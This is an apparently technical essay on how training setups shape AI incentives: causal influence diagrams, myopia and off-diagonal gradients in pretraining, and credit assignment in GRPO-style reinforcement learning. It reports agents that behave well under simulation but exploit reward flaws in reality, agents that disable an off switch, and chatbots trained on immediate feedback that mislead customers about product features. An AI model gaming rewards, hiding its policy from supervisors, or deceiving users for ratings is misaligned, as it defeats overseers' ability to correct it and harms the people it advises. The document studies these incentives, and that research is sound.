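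Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and it learned the same policy every time. The last column gives the reward when the agent ends up where it chose to go.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
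| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 3 |

The differences come from which action's estimate each update applies the −3 to. Q-learning applies it to the executed action, aborting, so its estimate for exploiting in reality stays high. It then values the choice of reality as if the exploit will go ahead, and so does Virtual Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt prove that, with enough exploration, both algorithms learn the values of a world with no supervisor. In the matching diagram, the only path from the supervisor's rule to the reward goes through the policy.

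Empirical Sarsa also assigns the −3 to aborting. But its estimate for choosing reality includes what actually happens next, so it learns not to choose reality. Its diagram includes overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so it has an incentive to avoid supervised situations but not to disguise its policy.

Evolution strategies are sensitive to every effect of the policy on total reward, including how the policy looks to the supervisor. They found the policy that behaves well in the simulation but in reality exploits the flaw in the reward. Although this policy earns the most, Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

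The algorithms split the same way in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves were random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch, so none did what a designer would want in both worlds.

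A designer can sometimes change this by altering what the code records. If the code logged the move the drunk agent intended, the randomness would count as part of the world, and a Q-learning agent would learn to avoid the whisky.

All these agents learned from the same kinds of world, so no one could have predicted their differences from a diagram of the world alone. The problems are tiny, but the results agree with the convergence proofs. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect of the scored window in transformers, the type of network behind language models. Transformers trained on the final outcome behaved most like a planner that looks ahead to the end, while those trained on one-step progress behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. A third group received rewards at every step, designed to leave the best overall policy unchanged. This group stayed close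 to the full planner, so frequent rewards alone don't shorten the window.

### How a drawing can mislead

Even a careful diagram depends on what the designer treats as the agent. Carey draws the same Q-learner in two ways. In the first, the agent chooses an action to raise the reward. The next state lies on the path from action to reward, so the agent has an incentive to control that state. In the second, the agent chooses an action to raise its own estimate of that action's value. The estimate depends only on the current state and the action, so the next state is off the path and the incentive disappears. The program is the same in both drawings, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

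It also matters where a score comes from. To stop a recommender from manipulating users' opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. They warn that this model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) shows why the diagram can't confirm this. If the developer trains the model on ordinary click data, its predictions depend on how people's opinions respond to posts, and the recommender adapts to that response. The diagram looks the same whether or not the developer has avoided this. The paper concludes that the path test is trustworthy only if how each non-decision node works doesn't depend on how the other nodes work.

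For a chatbot, this means asking what data the developer used to train the scorer and any value estimate. An update to D1 might use only U1 and a forecast made right after the first reply, but if the developer fitted that forecast to later scores, those scores still affect which first replies training rewards.

### What the theory leaves open

For a single decision, the path test is sound, meaning that a missing path always rules the incentive out. It is also complete, meaning that any diagram with a path has the incentive under some choice of numbers. The numbers in a particular run may still produce no incentive, and Carey notes that nobody has established how often a path comes with an actual incentive.

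For diagrams with several decisions, Carey proves only soundness. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a related test, due to Koller and Milch, for whether the best rule at one decision can depend on the rule at another. The chatbot's best first reply can depend on how it writes the second if later scores count toward the first, but not if each reply earns only its own score.

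A path through a later decision carries an effect only if the agent uses what it observes when making that decision. Researchers have a complete graphical test for which observations are useful in "soluble" diagrams, where the decisions can be ordered so that, at each one, the agent either knows what came before or has no use for what it has forgotten. A diagram is insoluble if, for example, two copies of a chatbot each write half of an answer and neither can see what the other knows or chooses. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024), also a chapter of Carey's thesis, extends the test to more insoluble cases but does not complete it.

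A fixed graph also works poorly when the arrows can change. For example, a customer may leave after a bad first reply, so there is no second reply. Carey suggests using probability trees or game trees here, since each branch can have its own structure. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) uses trees to study what information is worth to an agent that forgets, but it does not provide a path test for control incentives.

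Diagrams also don't show how large an effect is, as in the example of the chatbot's tedious questions, or whether a learner will find it. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at a very low price. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their spending limits in the size of their bids, but they settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did when training scored one auction at a time. Farquhar and colleagues suspect the training setup caused this.

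Conversely, an agent may happen to take the first step of a harmful plan because that step also scores well inside a short window. Lengthening the window does not always raise the total reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the best possible total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

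## Next-token loss: what pretraining credits

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of existing text. The objective is short-sighted about the model's outputs, as people often say, because the loss at each position covers only one token and training gives a guess no credit for making later text easier to predict. But this doesn't extend to the computation inside the model, because losses at later positions do credit work done at earlier ones.

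### Guesses never become inputs

Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", with each word as one token. After "Tower", the loss depends on the probability the model gave to "is". The training code then feeds in the real "is", whatever the model guessed. This is called teacher forcing. In a causal influence diagram, the guess would have only one outgoing arrow, to its own loss. No path leads from the guess to any later loss, so the path test rules out an incentive to steer the text.

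Caspar Oesterheld gives a toy example in a comment on janus's 2023 essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. One part of a model, f, processes an input x. Another part, g₁, uses the result to predict z₁, and a third, g₂, uses the same result and the real z₁ to predict z₂. Say x is 10, z₁ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ is the eleventh, 89. If g₂ is too small to work out 89 alone, knowing the ninth number, 34, would help, and g₁ could pass that on by predicting 55.0000000000034.

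Training doesn't reward this trick. g₂ receives the real 55, so the extra digits never reach it, and the update to g₁ doesn't include the loss on z₂. The digits only make g₁'s prediction slightly worse. The update to f, however, uses both losses, so training rewards f for results that help with z₂ as well as z₁. Much of the computation inside a language model is like f in that its updates use the losses on more than one prediction.

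### The off-diagonal gradients

A transformer passes each position of a text through a stack of layers. After every layer, each position has a hidden state, a list of numbers that holds the results so far. Attention lets each position use the hidden states of earlier positions but not of later ones. The hidden states at "Tower" can therefore affect the prediction of "is" and every prediction after it, and gradients flow back along the same connections.

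The model uses the same weights θ at every position. To see where the credit goes, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, treat each position i as if it had its own copy, θᵢ. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the gradient of the total loss is a sum over pairs of positions:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

With three positions, the terms form an upper triangle:

| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 |
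|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights as used at 1** | ∇θ₁ ℓ₁ | ∇θ₁ ℓ₂ | ∇θ₁ ℓ₃ |
| **Weights as used at 2** | 0 | ∇θ₂ ℓ₂ | ∇θ₂ ℓ₃ |
| **Weights as used at 3** | 0 | 0 | ∇θ₃ ℓ₃ |

The zeros are there because a computation can't affect an earlier prediction. The diagonal terms credit each computation for the prediction at its own position, and the off-diagonal terms credit it for later predictions. For example, looking up the tower's location at "Tower" does little to help predict "is". But it can lower the loss two positions later, where the model predicts "Paris", and an off-diagonal term credits the lookup for that. According to janus, interpretability research has found that models recall facts about a noun when it first appears, before they need them.

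A model can also come to do this lookup without off-diagonal credit. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, take the hidden state at one position and layer and split the whole gradient into three parts:

- The direct part passes through that hidden state to the next prediction.
- The pre-cached part passes through it to later predictions.
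- The shared part bypasses it, but still changes the weights that compute it, because the model uses those weights at every position.

In some texts the next words after "Tower" are "in Paris", so the location is useful almost at once. Weights that learn the lookup from positions where it helps immediately will also perform it when the next word is "is". So finding information at a position where it has no immediate use doesn't prove that it is there because of losses at later positions.

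### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

Wu and colleagues name two explanations for hidden states that are useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later predictions, even if it is irrelevant to the current one. With breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to be useful for later ones. For instance, to predict "is" rather than "are", the model has to register that the subject is singular, and a later position can use the same information to predict "its".

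To separate the two, they train models with myopic descent, which is gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms. The code puts a stop-gradient on earlier hidden states. Later positions can still read these states, but their losses no longer affect how the model computes them.

Weights θ̃ are myopic if

θ̃ ∈ arg min over θ of Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

where the last argument is the weights at the current position and the others are the weights that produced the past. In words, no other weights would predict better given the past that θ̃ creates. This has the same form as performative stability, with hidden states in place of data. The myopia gap is the lowest loss that any myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss that any model can reach.

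Wu and colleagues prove that myopic descent converges to myopic weights, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which real networks don't have. They estimate the gap between myopic and ordinary gradient descent by training one model with each and comparing the losses.

### A task that needs preparation

The first experiment uses a task designed to require pre-caching. At each step n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability p. The correct output is xₙ if the flip is 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is 1.

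An efficient model computes sin(10xₙ) as soon as xₙ arrives and adds up the stored values when it needs them. The sine doesn't help with the output at step n, so only off-diagonal terms credit computing it then. A model that doesn't prepare must compute ten sines at once. The table gives the losses of two-layer transformers, divided by p. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
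|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that no later step will need a given sine, yet the ordinary model learned to compute it in advance. Wu and colleagues confirmed this with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the hidden states. After the first layer, the probes found sin(10xₙ) at step n.

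A second experiment, on multiplication, shows the same credit reaching positions where there is almost nothing to predict. The researchers padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of five or ten digits. The extra zeros made the myopic model less accurate but the ordinary model more accurate, apparently because the ordinary model used those positions for intermediate work.

### Ordinary text

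The difference is much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, from scratch on 64-token passages.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only on current predictions, but reading the ordinary model's hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, without any off-diagonal credit. This favours breadcrumbs as the main explanation at this size. In the third row, a model optimised only for the current token, with the past supplied by the ordinary model, had a loss only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens did little to reduce the ordinary model's accuracy on the current one.

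Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and found that the gap widened steadily with size from 70 million weights upwards. The myopic versions started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary pretraining, so off-diagonal gradients had helped to shape their initial weights. That probably makes the measured gaps too small. janus reports the same trend from informal experiments on models of 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, but gives no figures and warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence.

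Size isn't the only factor. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories, and the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is six times GPT-2's. The data and models differed, but part of the difference may also come from where each team put the stop-gradient. Attention reads a hidden state by first multiplying it by certain weights. Wu and colleagues let the current loss train those weights on earlier positions, whereas Rofin and colleagues put the stop-gradient after the multiplication, which blocks that learning too. "Myopic training" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

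Rofin and colleagues also studied what the later losses contribute. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well as the ordinary ones, so simple syntax doesn't need pre-caching. But pre-caching helped the ordinary model represent how far into the story a passage was.

A transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represents even the squares that have no bearing on the next legal move, though less accurately. In a similar analysis of this model, the direct gradient contributed nothing measurable to the representations of those squares. The pre-cached part contributed a little, and the shared part contributed more.

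Retraining Gemma 2, a full-sized language model, was too expensive, so the researchers removed individual features and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features that best revealed upcoming tokens tended to matter most for the next prediction, which again supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

### Planning within a text

Several teams have looked for planning in finished models. Their results describe behaviour, and they bear on credit only indirectly.

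*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". It already represented "rabbit" at the line break. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, so the planned word had also shaped the words before it.

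In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found similar effects in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They pushed the hidden state of a single token near the end of the first line towards a different rhyme, which changed both the final rhyme and the words leading up to it. The 23 included base models, which have had no chat training, so pretraining alone can produce this behaviour.

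Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter test and got weaker results. They checked whether the earlier words make the planned word more likely. Qwen-3 models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the word after it, "accountant". Of the five sizes they studied in detail, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. In couplets, they could switch the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not make the new rhyme more likely. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion weights.

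A model can also hold information about a later word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. But when they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. The effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B because they still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

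How far ahead a model prepares varies with the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that small models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a graph held information about much later ones. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before answering. On problems with several dependent steps, the hidden states revealed the final answer only near the end of the reasoning.

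A model can learn to choose "an" before "accountant" without credit from later losses, because "an" is itself the next token and the diagonal term already rewards working out which noun is coming. Kinniment makes the general point in an online discussion of myopia that a model that minimizes loss on the next token alone can still be good at modelling later ones. A rhyme stored at a line break is a better candidate for off-diagonal credit, because the first word of the new line seldom depends on it, but breadcrumbs or shared weights could still be responsible. To find out, someone would have to train the same model without the off-diagonal terms and see whether the stored rhyme disappears.

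Teacher forcing may also weaken the pressure to plan, a suggestion Hanna and Ameisen credit to Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. A model that wrongly favours "a" incurs a higher loss at that token, but the real text then supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't stop it from predicting "accountant" next.

### Three senses of myopia

The essay by janus distinguishes three meanings of "myopic", which have different answers for pretraining:

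| Sense | Meaning | Does pretraining encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | The model doesn't think about the future. | No. Predicting a good chess player's next move takes thought about the moves after it. |
| Value myopia | The model cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction. | No. Off-diagonal gradients reward accuracy over the rest of the sequence. |
| Consequence-blindness | The model ignores the effects of its outputs. | Yes. The text is fixed, so a guess has no effect on what comes next. |

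If the model wrote some of the training text, its outputs did affect the data, and janus warns that the argument for consequence-blindness then holds only in part.

The value row led to a dispute in the comments. janus writes that a model "can and will" give up some accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later ones. David Krueger, lead author of the earlier paper on hidden incentives, asked whether this would hold even with infinite capacity. Oesterheld thought it would not, and doubted that janus meant to claim it would. In his toy model, f has to sacrifice accuracy on one prediction for the other only if it is too small to support both fully.

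Oesterheld's answer seems right. With unlimited capacity at every position, a model could make the best possible next-token prediction and still store whatever later positions might need. In principle the myopia gap would vanish too, because each position could recompute everything from the raw text. But real models have limited capacity, so the practical question is how much predicting the next token and storing information for later positions interfere with each other.

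Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this with a model that processes every token in two steps, one for each job. The hidden states from the first step stay available to all later positions, while those from the second are used to predict the next token and expire after 64 tokens. The model's loss was lower than a standard transformer's by 0.042 at 53 million weights and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion.

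Much of the widening advantage that Monea and colleagues point to comes from the extra step. A control model that had the same extra computation but did both jobs in one place also improved more as it grew. The advantage over this control stayed at about 0.02 at all five sizes. This suggests that the two jobs interfere slightly, and that the interference stayed about the same across a thirtyfold increase in size. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per model.

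This is compatible with a myopia gap that grows with model size. Wu and colleagues explain that the gap is how much worse later predictions get when the model doesn't prepare for them, minus how much better current predictions get. A larger model may have more that is worth preparing.

### Where the window ends

An off-diagonal term exists only if information can pass from the earlier position to the later one, directly or through positions in between. The scored window for a computation therefore runs from its own prediction to the end of the text that the model processes together. The window is at most the context length, which was 4,096 tokens in Monea and colleagues' runs and 64 in Wu and colleagues'. If the code splits a long document into separate sequences, losses in one sequence don't credit computations in another.

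The window can also end sooner, at the end of a document. Documents vary in length, so developers usually pack several into one sequence. Monea and colleagues put an end marker between documents and blocked attention from one document to another. They also left out the loss at the end marker, where the model would have had to predict the start of an unrelated document, so no credit crossed from one document to another. Without the block on attention, a loss in one document could send gradients into computation in the document before it, even if the two are unrelated. A loss mask, by contrast, can remove a token's own loss while leaving the credit it receives from later tokens.

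Multi-token prediction changes what each position has to predict. Instead of one token, the loss at position i covers the next k:

ℓᵢ = −log p(xᵢ₊₁) − log p(xᵢ₊₂) − … − log p(xᵢ₊ₖ)

where each probability depends only on the text up to position i. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes several versions, including the one in DeepSeek-V3, which uses an extra module for each additional token.

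The window still ends in the same place, because ordinary off-diagonal terms already reach the end of the context. But a position now receives credit for several later tokens through its own loss, whether or not later positions read its hidden states. It also has to predict those tokens without seeing the real text in between. In the accountant example with k = 2, the model must predict "accountant" before it sees "an", which removes some of the help that teacher forcing gives. The targets are still real text, so the model's guesses get no credit for changing what follows.

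In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues describe a related method. At selected positions, the model feeds its hidden states back into itself for several steps, and training compares the results with the next several real tokens. They report that this method clearly outperformed ordinary next-token training on mazes, Sudoku and a logical reasoning test.

Multi-token losses can also make up for credit that a designer has cut elsewhere. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) placed stop-gradients between blocks of layers instead of between positions, so each block learned only from its own loss. With next-token losses, all the blocks' losses followed nearly the same course, which suggests that the early blocks were not preparing much for the later ones. The penalty in final loss was smallest when the first block had a multi-token loss. In a 400-million-weight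 model, that penalty was 0.027 with two blocks and 0.062 with four.

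## Reward for a single response

When a developer trains a model on replies it writes itself, the model's guesses become part of the text it reads, which never happens in pretraining. For each prompt in a dataset, the model writes a complete reply, a scorer gives the reply one number, and the resulting advantage multiplies the update to every token. For tasks with a checkable result, the scorer may be a program that compares the final answer with the right one, runs unit tests or checks a proof, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes.

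### One large action or many small ones

There are two ways to describe this training. In the first, the whole reply y to a prompt x is a single action:

change in weights = learning rate × A · ∇log π(y | x)

where A is the advantage. In the second, which *From r to Q* (2024) sets out formally, each token is an action. The situation is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and a special end token finishes the episode. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, explain that only the end token earns the scorer's reward. Without discounting, the return is then the same from every token, so every token gets the same multiplier:

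change in weights = learning rate × Σₜ A · ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the two updates are equal.

Tokens no longer receive equal credit if the code discounts rewards. With γ at 0.99, the first token of a 120-token reply gets only 30% of the score. Lambert sees no principled reason for this, because the score is for the whole reply. The PPO algorithm also uses value estimates to give each token its own advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues found this unnecessary. On every dataset and model they tried, PPO was outperformed by a method that treats the whole reply as one action and compares its score with the average for other replies to the same prompt.

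### Written tokens become inputs

In a causal influence diagram, each token the model writes now has arrows to all the tokens after it, and through them to the score. Suppose a chatbot starts its answer to a maths problem by defining a variable, which lets it set up the right equation six lines later. The reward for the correct answer raises the probability of the opening line. Within a reply, the model is therefore no longer trained to ignore the consequences of its outputs.

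As in pretraining, credit also passes through hidden states, so training can reinforce an early computation for what it stores there as well as for the tokens it writes.

Tokens that contributed nothing, or that were wrong, also receive credit. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model had to turn one string into another by a chain of rewrites. It earned 1 if the chain was properly formatted and ended in the target, and 0 otherwise. The check did not require each rewrite to obey the rules, so a chain that reached the target through an illegal step earned full reward, and the tokens in that step were credited along with the rest.

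A designer can make credit more precise by scoring each step of the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) tried this, setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for the current step and all later ones. A step still gets credit for the steps after it, but no longer for the ones before it.

### Comparing four replies

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common way to compute the advantage. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and each reply is measured against the group:

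advantage = (reply's score − group's mean score) ÷ group's standard deviation

Say the model writes four replies to the question about red wine on a cotton shirt. Their mean score is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.224.

| Reply | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt, then cold water, with a compliment on the shirt | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| Soda water | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
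| A suggestion to try a dry cleaner | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| Hot water, which sets the stain | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The update makes every token of the first reply more likely, including the compliment, and every token of the last one less likely. (The original version also averages over the tokens in each reply, so each token of a long reply gets a smaller push.)

Each reply is compared only with other replies to the same prompt, so anything all four share adds nothing to their advantages. If they all ended with the teaser about tomorrow's stain and the scorer gave higher scores for teasers, all four scores would rise equally and the advantages would not change. Training can reinforce the teaser only when some replies have it and others don't. If all the scores are identical, the group gives no signal, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes.

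Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 would produce exactly the advantages in the table. When four replies are about equally good, a scorer's slight bias toward flattery can influence the update as much as a large difference in accuracy would in another group. The division is optional, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trains a model on science and maths problems without it.

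The other replies' scores count negatively toward each reply's advantage, so training would reward a reply for making the rest of its group worse. Normally a reply can't do this, because the model writes each one separately from the same prompt. If the replies share anything they can change, such as a folder of files, a designer should check whether one reply can affect another.

### The pull towards the starting model

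Most versions of this training add the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before the run. If the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward, the reply is scored by

score − β · log (reply's probability under the current model ÷ its probability under the reference model)

where β sets the penalty's strength. This adds an incentive to write text that the reference model would also have been likely to write. The penalty depends only on the reply, so it brings no later events into the scored window.

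Tang and Munos give the policy that maximizes this combined reward. Its probability for each reply is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A behaviour that the reference model rarely shows can therefore become common if it scores well enough and β is small.

GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss, with a different estimate of the divergence. Tang and Munos show that for a single choice, this estimate actually minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over what the reference model would write. The resulting policy is different. Suppose a reply consists of one token, and the reference model gives a 1% chance to a token that scores 1 and a 99% chance to a token that scores 0.5. Their two formulas give these final probabilities for the better token:

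| β | Penalty in the reward | GRPO's usual penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% |

In this example, the same β restrains a rare, high-scoring behaviour less under GRPO. The figures use raw scores, and dividing them by the standard deviation changes how much the score counts relative to the penalty. For longer replies, the token-by-token version of GRPO's penalty doesn't match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole replies.

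Some developers drop the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* did so because a second model didn't fit in memory. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trained a model to make slides, also set β to zero. That worked for 200 steps, but over 1,000 steps the accumulated drift led to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety. Dropping the penalty doesn't change the window, but it removes a restraint on how far training can move the model toward whatever the score rewards.

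Resetting the reference model also weakens the penalty on drift. In the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, each round starts by copying the current model into the reference, so the penalty limits drift within a round but not over the whole run.

### What falls outside the window

In the standard setup, as Lambert points out, prompts come from a dataset and a reply does not determine the next prompt. Three kinds of effect are therefore uncredited:

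- **The user's next message.** The run contains no user who could send one.
- **What the user does with the answer.** Nobody washes the shirt before the score arrives.
- **Other conversations**, whether with the same person or with someone else.

The window closes when the scorer returns the reward, which can be some time after the last token. In *Learning to Present*, the training code ran the tool calls in each reply before scoring it, so the effects of those calls were inside the window. A failed call received a reward of −1, and output the code couldn't parse received −2.

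The update also holds the scorer fixed. A reply earns credit for getting a high score from the current scorer, even by exploiting a flaw such as a bias toward long answers, but not for changing how the scorer will rate later replies. Replies can still affect later scoring. Iterative GRPO, for example, retrains the scorer between rounds on data sampled from the current model, mixed with 10% of older data. The update ignores this effect, as it ignores the weights' effect on how episodes start.

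### A forecast can enter the score

The user's return tomorrow is outside the window, so it cannot change the update, but the rater's guess about it may. A rater who reads the teaser may lower the score because the teaser looks like an attempt to create a habit, or may raise it if the instructions to raters favor "engaging" replies.

Carlsmith leaves such predictions out of his definition of the incentivized episode, although he notes that a perfect prediction could lead to the same update as waiting for the outcome.

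Real predictions are imperfect, so the distinction has practical consequences. Carlsmith expects such assessments to be noisier than rewards based on what actually happened. For instance, a supervisor may be able to tell that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. The model may also learn to produce good assessments rather than good results. The path test shows why: a path runs from the reply through the rater's beliefs to the score, and none runs through the real outcome. (A designer may want a forecast in the score anyway, as in MONA.)

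Waiting for the real outcome means a rater doesn't have to guess it, but it can give the model an incentive to influence that outcome. *Future-as-Label* (2026) avoids both problems for forecasting tasks. The model predicts whether an event will happen using only information from before a cutoff date, and its reward depends on what happened. The outcome is already settled when training runs, so no prediction can affect it.

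### Scoring after simulated consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a rater's forecast is replaced. They trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or none.

The researchers measured how well the customer really did. Buying nothing gave a utility of 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature gave −1. If the customer bought a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product gave 1.

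A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave feedback by comparing pairs of conversations. In one version of the training, it judged them right after the advice. In the other, a "world model" first simulated the outcome of the purchase, for example by revealing whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer needed. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

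| When the feedback was given | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the advice | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that pleased customers but misled them. In one example, it told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when none did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. Hindsight training also did more than talk customers out of buying, since that would have given a utility of 0 and the measured utility was positive.

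The effect also appeared in a study with 200 human participants, which used versions of Llama-3-8B trained directly on the preference pairs. Participants initially gave the two chatbots nearly the same ratings, 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the rating for immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the rating for hindsight was 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 with immediate feedback and 0.43 with hindsight, and the regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, were 64% and 23%.

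Training used simulated outcomes rather than real ones, so in Carlsmith's terms hindsight simulation is still a forecast. A world model now makes that forecast instead of the customer. A customer's forecast depends on what the chatbot has just said, so the chatbot can raise its score by making the customer too optimistic. Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so the chatbot's claims can't distort the simulated outcome. The advice can still affect which product the customer buys, which is the effect the designers want to credit. The smaller world model worked almost as well despite simulating outcomes less accurately, which suggests that keeping the forecast independent of the chatbot's claims matters more than making it precise, at least in a task this simple.

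Persuasion can still influence the rater, who sees the conversation as well as the outcome. The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps can misstate the difference in value between two courses of action by up to γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of the reward per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the maximum error is 3.1 times the range after ten steps and 0.05 times after fifty. The main consequence of a purchase appears almost at once, but Liang and colleagues expect decisions that play out over many stages to need simulations that adapt to the situation.

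## Masks, length normalisation and cut-offs inside the window

A few lines of code between the scorer and the weights average the loss, handle unfinished replies and skip some tokens. Two runs with the same scorer and the same episode can reward different behaviour because these lines differ.

### Dividing by length

The original GRPO divides each reply's loss by the number of tokens in the reply. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer.

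The division amounts to shrinking the advantage of the whole reply:

change in weights = learning rate × (A ÷ length) · ∇log π(y | x)

Length is now part of the multiplier, so the update is the same as if the scorer had given the short wrong answer −0.01 and the long one −0.001. Both become less likely, but the short one's probability falls faster, and the remaining wrong answers therefore tend to be long. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones.

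Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The table shows the push per token for two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1. It leaves out GRPO's further division by the number of replies, which affects both answers equally.

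| The code divides by | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's own length | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| All tokens in the group (here 1,100) | −0.0009 | −0.0009 |
| A constant (here 2,000) | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

A designer can make up for a smaller push with a higher learning rate, so only a difference between the two columns matters. Length still has a slight effect under DAPO's rule, because a very long reply raises the total token count and so weakens the push on every reply in its group, including itself. Dividing by a constant removes that effect too.

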